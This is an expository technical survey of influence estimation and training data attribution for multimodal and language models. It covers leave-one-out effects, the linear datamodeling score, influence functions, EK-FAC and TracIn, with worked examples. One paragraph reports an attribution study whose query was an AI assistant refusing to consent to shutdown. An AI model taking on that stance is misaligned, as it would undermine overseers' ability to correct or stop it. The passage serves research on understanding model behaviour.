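# Influence estimation: tracing what multimodal models learn back to their training data

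## What it means for a training example to influence a model

Influence estimation, or training data attribution, is the study of how individual training examples shape what a machine-learning model does. An influence method scores every training example by how much it contributed to one piece of a trained model's behaviour. The idea comes from robust statistics, where influence functions describe how far a single observation moves an estimate. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. The survey's list of current applications includes choosing training data, tracing factual statements to their sources and defending models against poisoned data. Researchers have more recently applied these methods to multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text.

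*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images and was trained on about 665,000 examples from ten sources. None of the ten is a chart dataset. Yet when Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a version on the whole mixture for *ICONS*, it scored 17.5 out of 100 on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. An influence estimation method has to identify which examples, if any, produced that score. Book covers are one candidate, since 80,000 of the examples contain questions about the text printed on them. The skill may also owe little to any of the 665,000 examples and have already been present in the underlying language model. When Wu and colleagues trained on a random fifth of the mixture, the score fell only to 15.1, so most of the examples can be removed without much damage to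 this skill.

### A counterfactual definition

The influence of a training example is the difference between what the model does and what it would have done if the example had been left out of training. Claims about influence are therefore causal claims about the training process.

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an example z. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training consists of many parameter updates, each a small step against the gradient:

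θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset.

The query, written z′, is the example or set of examples whose loss or output an influence method sets out to explain. If θ(D) stands for the parameters that result from training on the dataset D, the leave-one-out effect of z on z′ is

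ℓ(z′; θ(D without z)) − ℓ(z′; θ(D))

A positive value means that the loss on the query is higher when z is missing, so z helped. Influence scores follow the same convention, so a positive score means that training on z lowers the loss on z′. A larger absolute value means a stronger effect. Some papers reverse the sign. Wu and colleagues first define influence as the change in the query's loss after one update on z, which is negative for a helpful example. They then rank examples by the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive for a helpful example.

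### Three kinds of model, three losses

The meaning of an influence score depends on the loss, which depends on the type of model. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) sorts most current architectures into three families, leaving aside newer models that both interpret and generate images.

Contrastive image-text models match pictures with captions. The best-known, CLIP, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Its image encoder and text encoder turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. For a batch of N pairs, the training procedure computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that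 of the N² − N false ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, that comes to about a billion pairings per step. The loss on a pair depends on which other pairs share its batch, so an example has no fixed loss, which complicates attribution.

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In the latent diffusion design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, an autoencoder first compresses the image into a smaller code. Training adds random noise ε to that code, in an amount that depends on a randomly chosen time step t, and the network learns to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error

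‖ε − ε_θ(uₜ, t, y)‖²

where uₜ is the noisy code, ε_θ the network's prediction and y the text prompt. The prompt enters through cross-attention, a mechanism by which the image layers draw on the words. To produce a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The loss on a training image is therefore an average over many noise draws and time steps. It also measures noise prediction, which is some distance from what people usually want to attribute, such as the style of a finished picture.

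The third family, vision-language models, connects a language model to an image encoder so that it can respond to images in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with the original LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into features. A projector, a single matrix in this first version, converts them into vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings, and the language model processes these vectors along with the question. The first stage of training adjusts only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, fine-tunes the projector and the language model on triples of image, instruction and answer. The image encoder stays fixed in both stages.

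In one such triple, the image shows people packing luggage into a car in an underground garage. The instruction is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?", and the answer identifies a black sport utility vehicle. GPT-4 wrote these questions and answers from human captions and the coordinates of the objects, without access to the picture itself. The loss counts only the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer a:

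ℓ(z; θ) = − Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | image, instruction, earlier answer tokens)

The image and the question matter to the gradient only through the answer they should lead to.

### The LLaVA-665K pool

The LLaVA-1.5 mixture, which researchers call LLaVA-665K, has become a common testing ground for influence methods on vision-language models. It breaks down as follows.

| Type of data | Sources | Examples |
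|---|---|---|
| Conversations about images | LLaVA's own instruction data | 158,000 |
| General questions about images | VQAv2, GQA, OKVQA, A-OKVQA | 230,000 |
| Text in images | OCR-VQA, TextCaps | 102,000 |
| Regions and objects | RefCOCO, Visual Genome | 134,000 |
| Conversations without images | ShareGPT | 40,000 |

LLaVA-1.5's instruction dataset is small and old by late 2026. The instruction data of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) has 22 million examples, about 33 times as many, and includes a category for charts and tables. Researchers still use LLaVA-1.5 because anyone can repeat its training. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) includes the 7-billion-parameter version among its test models, which were chosen for their reproducible pipelines and public data.

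Many experiments on this pool save memory by using LoRA, or low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*, 2021), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to each layer. In Wu and colleagues' setup, 338.7 million of the 7.4 billion parameters are trainable, or 4.6 per cent, so the gradients that an influence method has to store are proportionally smaller. But the scores describe LoRA training and may not apply to a model whose developers adjust every weight.

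### Why nobody retrains once per example

The most direct way to apply this definition is to remove one example, retrain the model, compare the result with the original, and repeat this for every other example. Liu and colleagues report that visual instruction tuning of LLaVA-1.5 takes about 20 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Retraining once for each of the 665,000 examples would take 13.3 million hours, or roughly 1,500 years, on one such machine. Faster chips would reduce this time, but not by a factor of thousands, and a thousand of these machines would still need a year and a half.

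Even then the results would be hard to interpret, because two training runs on identical data with different random seeds produce different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared this seed noise with the effect of changing the training subset. For a small image classifier, the variance from the seed was 3.43 times the variance from the subset at the median query. For two small text models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Those subsets differ in many examples at once. A single example among 665,000 presumably has a far smaller effect, and each leave-one-out measurement would need many repeat runs to distinguish that effect from the noise.

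Redundancy is another difficulty. Liu and colleagues repeat each A-OKVQA question in the training mixture, once for every answer option. Removing one copy leaves the others in place, so the leave-one-out effect can be close to zero even for a question that matters a good deal.

Leave-one-out retraining therefore serves as a check when the model is small or only a handful of examples are tested. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) names correlation with leave-one-out effects and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as two widely accepted tests of whether influence scores predict the effects of retraining.

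### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the LDS as a test that removes many examples at a time. The recipe, for a given influence method and query, is this:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used subsets of half the data, 100 of them in general and 64 for diffusion models.
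2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its output on the query, for instance the negative of its loss. Do this with R random seeds per subset and average.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples it contains. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the M predictions and the M measured outputs. It is 1 if the two orderings agree, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.
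5. Repeat for many queries and take the average.

Suppose four examples A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. Adding the scores gives the subsets AB, AD, BD and CD predicted values of 4, 1, −1 and −2. If retraining on these subsets gives losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the method has ranked the best and worst subsets correctly but swapped the middle two, for a rank correlation of 0.8.

The LDS compares only ranks, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged, and a high LDS does not mean that the predicted effects have the right size. The sum in step 3 also assumes that the effects of examples add up, which fails when two examples are useful only together or when one makes the other redundant. In one case from *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), with data divided into groups, a predictor that allowed for interactions reached a rank correlation of 0.738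 with the retraining results, while the additive scores derived from it had an LDS of 0.386. A low LDS can therefore result from interactions in the data as well as from a poor method.

Seed noise also lowers the LDS. In the analysis by Vary and colleagues, it divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R) when results are averaged over R seeds, where λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance. They derive this for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and it holds approximately for ranks. With λ = 3.43, as in their image classifier, a method would get 48 per cent of its noise-free score with one seed and 77 per cent with five. This probably explains why *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports better scores for several methods as R grows. LDS figures from papers with different seed counts are therefore not directly comparable.

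The LDS takes far less compute than leaving out every example in turn, but it still requires 500 training runs for a hundred half-size subsets with five seeds each. For LLaVA-1.5, that would take about seven months on one eight-GPU machine if training time scales with the amount of data. Vary and colleagues estimated the seed noise and corrected for it, which reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer runs. They tested this only on small image and text models, and the compute required for the LDS still limits most such tests to that scale.

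### Influence and similarity

An approach that needs much less computation is to look for training examples that resemble the query. For the chart question, this would mean searching LLaVA-665K for the examples that look most like a chart. Resemblance may be a fair first guess at influence, but the two are different, and retraining can show by how much.

Park and colleagues ran that experiment on CLIP-type models trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples (less than 0.5 per cent of the data) that their own method, TRAK, scored as most helpful, and retrained from scratch. The cosine similarity between the target image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's own vector space lowered it by only 0.11. One target's nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear,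 had a negative score, meaning that by TRAK's estimate it made the link between the target image and its caption harder to learn. For a photograph of giraffes, the most helpful examples had captions that shared the phrase "a couple of animals", often with no giraffe in the picture.

The same paper has a parallel result for mT5-small, a text-only model fine-tuned on short passages and then tested on facts. Removing the passages that TRAK picked cut accuracy by 34 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for removing the passages that state a fact outright.

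Influence might even cross from one kind of data to another. All the image instructions in LLaVA-665K are in English, yet LLaVA-1.5 can answer questions about images in other languages. Its larger version scored 63.6 per cent on a Chinese benchmark, compared with 56.7 for Qwen-VL-Chat, which was trained on Chinese image instructions. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset's 40,000 ShareGPT conversations, which are multilingual and contain no images, so a search for similar images would not find them. This explanation is plausible but untested. The skill might instead come from Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, which had already been fine-tuned on ShareGPT data before it was connected to an image encoder. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 without the 40,000 conversations would show how much of the skill depends on them.

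## Influence functions and the curvature of the loss

An influence function estimates how a model's trained parameters would change if one example were removed from the training data, without retraining the model. It uses a derivative to measure how the parameters respond to a slight change in the example's weight, then extrapolates linearly to complete removal. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974, two years after Jaeckel described a close relative, the infinitesimal jackknife. Early applications were small; a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg has 24 observations and ten parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with thousands of parameters, including neural networks.

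### Reweighting one example

Suppose training on n examples finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises R(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ), and the minimum moves to a nearby point θ_ε. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ_ε) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

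H (dθ_ε/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ_ε/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the training loss curves around θ*. By the chain rule, the loss on a query z′ changes at the rate −∇ℓ(z′; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*). Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The leave-one-out effect is then approximately 1/n times

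I(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z′; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

This is the influence score. Most papers drop the factor 1/n because it is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking. Koh and Liang give the derivative for adding weight, which has the opposite sign.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) is the training example's pull on each parameter. It is large for examples that the model fits badly, which is why outliers and mislabelled examples often get extreme scores. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The same pull moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves steeply, because there the rest of the data holds them in place. The inner product with ∇ℓ(z′) then converts the parameter change into a change in the query's loss.

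Koh and Liang show that leaving out the middle factor, H⁻¹, distorts the scores. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed scores for a test image of a 7. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images have a non-negative inner product. With the full formula, many 7s scored as harmful.

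### A worked example: the mean of four numbers

The simplest useful example is a model with one parameter, θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ℓ(x; θ) = ½(θ − x)². The best fit is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 moves the best fit to 2, a shift of −2.

The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, so the outlier's gradient at the fitted value is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. The predicted shift is (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which is too small in magnitude.

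The formula uses the curvature of the loss over all the data, including the example being removed. Each of the four numbers contributes one unit of curvature to the summed loss, so the formula divides the 10's pull of 6 by 4 and estimates a shift of 1.5. Removing the 10 leaves only three units of curvature, so the actual shift is 6 divided by 3, or 2.

The other error comes from approximating the loss curve with a straight line. For a query value of 1, the gradient is 3, so the predicted change in loss is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The loss actually falls from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of −4. For a query value of 3, the gradient is 1 and the predicted change is −1.5, but the true change is zero because the fit moves from one unit above 3 to one unit below it. The tangent at 4 keeps falling below 3, where the loss curve rises again.

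*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the understated shift by using the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. In logistic regression and similar models, this amounts to multiplying the usual estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h, the leverage, measures how much of the relevant curvature comes from the removed example. Here h is 1/4, so the multiplier is 4/3 and the estimate changes from −1.5 to exactly −2.

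| Query | True change in loss | Original formula | Corrected shift, straight line | Corrected shift, actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4.5 | −6 | −4 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |

In this example, correcting the parameter alone makes the loss predictions worse, because the two errors had partly cancelled. Evaluating the query's loss at the corrected parameter eliminates both errors but requires a new evaluation for each removal.

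With a thousand numbers instead of four, h would be 1/1,000 and the correction would be negligible. The correction matters when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more, because a single example can then account for much of the curvature in some direction. The LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 has roughly 500 trainable parameters for each of its 665,000 examples, so h may not be small.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both formulas with actual retraining on image, text and audio classification, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training set. The original formula typically underestimated the effects, and the rescaled one mostly matched them. Their analysis also explains why influence functions often rank removals well but get the sizes of their effects wrong. If all examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every score by about the same number, so the order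 and the LDS don't change. In a cat-versus-dog task the leverages evidently differed, and the original formula got the order wrong too. All these experiments used logistic regression on fixed features. The correction also still requires an inverse Hessian.

### Why deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is zero. Developers usually stop training a deep network before that point, to save compute or avoid overfitting. The network may also have many equally good minima, in which case retraining without a given example does not have a unique solution.

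The Hessian also causes problems, because the formula divides by the curvature in each direction. A pull of size 1 moves the parameters by 0.5 along a direction with curvature 2, but by 100 along one with curvature 0.01. If the curvature in some direction is zero, the Hessian is singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the formula gives no answer. Curvature can also be negative away from a minimum, and a value of −0.01 gives a movement of −100, which is in the wrong direction. Large networks have many flat directions, so these cases can dominate a score.

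The usual repair has two parts. Damping adds a positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction (this λ has nothing to do with the noise ratio in the LDS correction). With λ = 0.1, the movements for curvatures of 2, 0.01 and 0 become about 0.48, 9 and 10. The other part replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

G = (1/n) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ

where Jᵢ describes how the network's outputs on example i change with the parameters, and Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. G treats the outputs as linear in the parameters and ignores the network's own curvature. It has no negative directions as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The score becomes

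∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, G matters less and less, and the ranking approaches that of the plain inner product of the two gradients.

Koh and Liang used damping on a small convolutional network that had not converged, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. The test was fairly favorable to the method, though, because it covered only the 100 examples with the largest scores and the retraining started from the already trained parameters.

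### What the damped formula estimates

Damping looks like a numerical convenience, but it changes the quantity that the formula approximates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified the new quantity and named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) − ε ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

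Here θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, converged or not, and f for the network's output. The middle term pushes the model to do worse on z, which imitates removing it. The last term keeps the parameters close to θˢ. The first keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they already are. D is the Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new output and a straight-line extrapolation from the old one:

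D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

For the loss in the worked example, this is ½(y − yˢ)². For squared error and cross-entropy, the first term is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels, so when ε = 0, the current parameters are the best solution even if training stopped early.

In the four-number example with λ = 1, the damped formula predicts a shift of −1.5/2 = −0.75 and solving the PBRF problem exactly gives −0.86, both far from the shift of −2 that retraining gives.

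Bae and colleagues split the distance between the damped estimate and retraining into five parts. Three are differences in the question:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a change near the trained ones.
- Damping penalises any movement away from the trained parameters.
- When training stopped early, retraining also fits the other examples further, and that change has little to do with z.

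The remaining two are actual errors, which come from the linear approximation and from inexact inversion of the matrix. In small image, regression and text models, the three differences accounted for most of the distance. The team also removed random examples, one at a time, from the training data of five image classifiers and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three possible references. The Pearson correlations were as follows.

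| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are noisy because each network had only 20 removals, so a correlation of −0.55 probably does not mean that the formula systematically predicts the opposite of the true effect. The agreement with the PBRF is much clearer, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of removing an example and retraining, and that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

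The PBRF has since become a standard for judging influence estimates. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of whole groups of examples, uses it this way. The PBRF takes less compute than retraining and is less noisy. But a high correlation with the PBRF shows only that an estimate approximates the PBRF well, not that it predicts the results of retraining. Someone who wants to cut LLaVA-665K to a fifth of its size needs to know how a new model trained on the remaining data will perform.

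### K-FAC and EK-FAC, step by step

Even the damped matrix is too large to store. For the 338.7 million LoRA parameters of LLaVA-1.5, it would have more than 10¹⁷ entries. Koh and Liang instead compute one vector per query, (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z′), and take its inner product with each training example's gradient to get that example's score. An iterative algorithm called LiSSA can approximate this vector using matrix-vector products, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. In one dimension, with curvature 0.5 and a query gradient of 1, the algorithm starts at 1 and repeatedly halves the current value and adds 1. This gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2, which is 1/0.5. In a large network, the algorithm can take thousands of steps, and it has to start again for every query. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse with a covariance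 over parameters near the trained ones.

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, simplifies the matrix until it is easy to invert. James Martens and Roger Grosse published it in 2015 as a way to speed up training. It works like this:

1. Ignore all curvature between different layers. G then consists of one separate block per layer.
2. Take a layer with M inputs and P outputs. For one input to the network, the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of two vectors: the activations a that enter the layer, and the gradient s of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. To match G, s has to come from labels drawn from the model's own predictions, not from the true labels.
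3. Average aaᵀ over the data to get an M × M matrix A, and ssᵀ to get a P × P matrix S.
4. Assume that a and s are statistically independent. The layer's block is then A ⊗ S, the Kronecker product, in which every entry of A multiplies a full copy of S.
5. Invert the two small matrices. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so for a gradient arranged as a P × M matrix V, the result is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million.

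The independence assumption in step 4 can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a single weight's input is 1 on half of the data and 0 on the rest, and its output gradient is also 1 on one half and 0 on the other. The true curvature is ½ if the two halves coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. K-FAC gives ¼ in both cases because it multiplies the two averages.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, corrects the scale. It computes the eigenvectors of A and S. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives MP directions in the space of the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature in each direction to be an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC instead measures it by averaging the squared component of the gradient along that direction over the data. In the one-weight example, this gives the correct ½ and 0. Damping then only adds λ to each measured value.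 The directions still come from K-FAC, so EK-FAC cannot correct the error when the true curvature lies along other directions.

### Scaling to large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for four text-only models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters; the largest model in earlier work was a vision transformer with 300 million. They checked the scores against the PBRF, on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, but did not compare them with retraining. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than a plain inner product of gradients. It was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries, because it does the slow matrix computations only once per model.

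One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training passages shared little with the refusal except short strings of words. One of them, about Anglican churches in colonial America, contained the word "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Influence also crossed between languages more readily in larger models. Influence was spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Less expectedly, a passage had a strong influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer.

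The scores cover only part of each model, since Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers. The scores also apply to the models before fine-tuning, so they cannot explain why a fine-tuned assistant gives one answer over another.

Once the curvature was dealt with, the gradients of the training examples became the main computational burden. Computing them for the whole corpus takes as much computation as training the model, and the team searched only a fraction of the corpus. *LoRIF* (2026) also treats storing or recomputing these gradients as a bottleneck separate from curvature, and many later methods compress them.

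### Whether better curvature gives better scores

Although the damped formula does not predict retraining very well, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The researchers trained classifiers on 8 × 8 images of digits, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They measured the LDS with 100 random half-size subsets and 50 seeds each, or 5,000 training runs per setting. The exact Hessian scored highest, sometimes tied with Gauss-Newton, followed by Gauss-Newton without the links between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

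They also measured how much each simplification contributes to the total error in the matrix and to the total loss in LDS. For an eight-layer network, the shares in per cent were:

| Simplification | Matrix error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Matrix error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4 | 72 | 0 | 5 |
| Dropping links between layers | 7 | 13 | 8 | 47 |
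| Kronecker directions (EK-FAC) | 30 | −2 | 51 | 9 |
| Uncorrected scale (K-FAC) | 60 | 18 | 41 | 39 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The negative entry means that the step slightly raised the LDS. The error a step adds to the matrix is a poor predictor of how much it lowers the LDS. After ten epochs, switching to Gauss-Newton accounts for 4 per cent of the matrix error but 72 per cent of the lost LDS. After a thousand epochs, that switch hardly matters, and ignoring the links between layers lowers the LDS the most. Fine-tuning runs are usually short (LLaVA-1.5 makes a single pass over its instruction data), so the early-training result could be more relevant to them, although these networks started from random weights rather than the pretrained weights used in fine-tuning.

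Hong and colleagues did not use damping or transformers, and they caution that the methods may rank differently in larger models. There is already some sign of this. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2-type text models, saw no clear gain from the eigenvalue correction, and used plain K-FAC.

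## Adding up influence along the training run

Influence functions are calculated at the end point of training. A second family of methods follows the training run instead, measuring how each example changed the query's loss when the model trained on it. These methods don't require the parameters to be at a minimum, and the simplest of them doesn't use the Hessian.

### One gradient step

Suppose the model takes one training step on z. If the step is small, the query's loss changes roughly in a straight line:

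ℓ(z′; θₜ₊₁) − ℓ(z′; θₜ) ≈ ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ)ᵀ(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

The parameters move by −η ∇ℓ(z; θₜ), so the change in loss is approximately

−η ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

A training step on z lowers the loss on z′ if the two gradients point in similar directions, raises it if they point in opposite directions, and leaves it unchanged if they are perpendicular.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) bases its method, TracIn, on this estimate. Ideally, the influence of z on the query z′ is the total reduction in the query's loss over all the steps that use z. If each step uses a single example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over training. With batches, there is no obvious way to divide the loss change among the examples, so TracIn uses the inner products and weights each example's inner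 product by 1/b in a batch of b.

Following every step would mean replaying the whole run for each new query. The practical version uses k saved checkpoints, θ₁ to θₖ:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θᵢ)

This treats z as if the model had trained on it once at each checkpoint. The formula can therefore also score examples that the model never trained on, which is useful for choosing data.

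Pruthi and colleagues tested the straight-line approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps. The choice of checkpoints mattered more than this approximation. One checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the step-by-step scores better than the final one, because gradients are small once the loss flattens.

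Their main test was finding wrong labels. They mislabelled a tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images, and ranked the images by self-influence, each example's influence on itself. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions (both methods used only the network's last layer). This is useful, but a method that is good at finding wrong labels may still fail to predict the effect of retraining.

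### Adam's steps and the length of answers

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each parameter's step separately. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an example's gradient is 1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another. Plain gradient descent moves the first parameter a hundred times as far. If those are typical gradients for the two parameters, √v is also about 1 and 0.01, and Adam moves both by about the same amount. A query that depends mainly on the second parameter would get a misleadingly small score from the plain formula.

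Pruthi and colleagues had noted that the formula should change with the optimizer. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for selecting text-only instruction data, adapts it to Adam by replacing the training example's gradient with its Adam update. The averages m and v in that update depend on earlier training, so LESS takes them from a short warm-up run on a random 5 per cent of the data.

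LESS also corrects for the length of the answer. Its loss is an average over the answer's tokens, so an example's gradient is an average of token gradients. These partly cancel, so long answers tend to have shorter gradient vectors. For example, suppose a query has gradient (1, 0) and every token gradient in two training examples has length 5. The short answer has one token, with gradient (3, 4). The long answer has four, with gradients (3, 4), (3, −4), (0, 5) and (4, −3), which average to (2.5, 0.5).

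| Example | Gradient | Length of gradient | Inner product with query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Long answer | (2.5, 0.5) | 2.55 | 2.5 | 0.98 |

The inner product ranks the short answer first, although the long answer's gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the query's. Cosine similarity divides by the gradient norms, which reverses the order. Xia and colleagues found that the uncorrected scores strongly favoured short examples and that models trained on examples selected this way did markedly worse. Wu and colleagues normalise gradients for the same reason when they score examples for LLaVA-1.5.

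Because of the normalisation, a cosine score no longer estimates how much the query's loss changes, and the scores no longer add up to the total fall in loss. The direction of the length bias also depends on whether the loss is averaged or summed over tokens. With a sum, the long answer's gradient would be (10, 2) and its inner product 10, so the uncorrected formula would favour longer answers instead.

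Ranking examples by the corrected score does help predict loss. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found that training on text examples closer to the query by LESS's measure reliably gave lower query loss, but not always better benchmark results.

### What later steps do to earlier ones

TracIn measures the effect of a step when the model takes it, but later training can undo that effect. The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, using the loss ½(θ − x)², shows how much this can matter. If θ starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the model trains on each number once, every step moves θ halfway towards the current number.

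If the 10 comes first, θ jumps to 5, and the steps on 1, 2 and 3 then take it to 3, 2.5 and 2.75. Without the 10, θ would have ended at 2.125. The 10 moved θ by 5, but each later step halved that shift, leaving only 0.625 at the end. If the 10 comes last, its full shift of 3.94 remains. For a query value of 3, the step on the 10 lowers the loss from 4.5 to 2 when it comes first, so even the ideal version of TracIn gives it a score of 2.5. Leaving that step out would raise the final loss by only 0.35.

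Unrolling methods follow each step's effect through the rest of training. For a constant learning rate and a run of T steps, the effect of removing z from step s is approximately

η ∇ℓ(z′; θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z; θₛ)

where Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step k. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the change that z made. In the example, H is 1 and every factor is 0.5, so three of them leave an eighth of the original shift.

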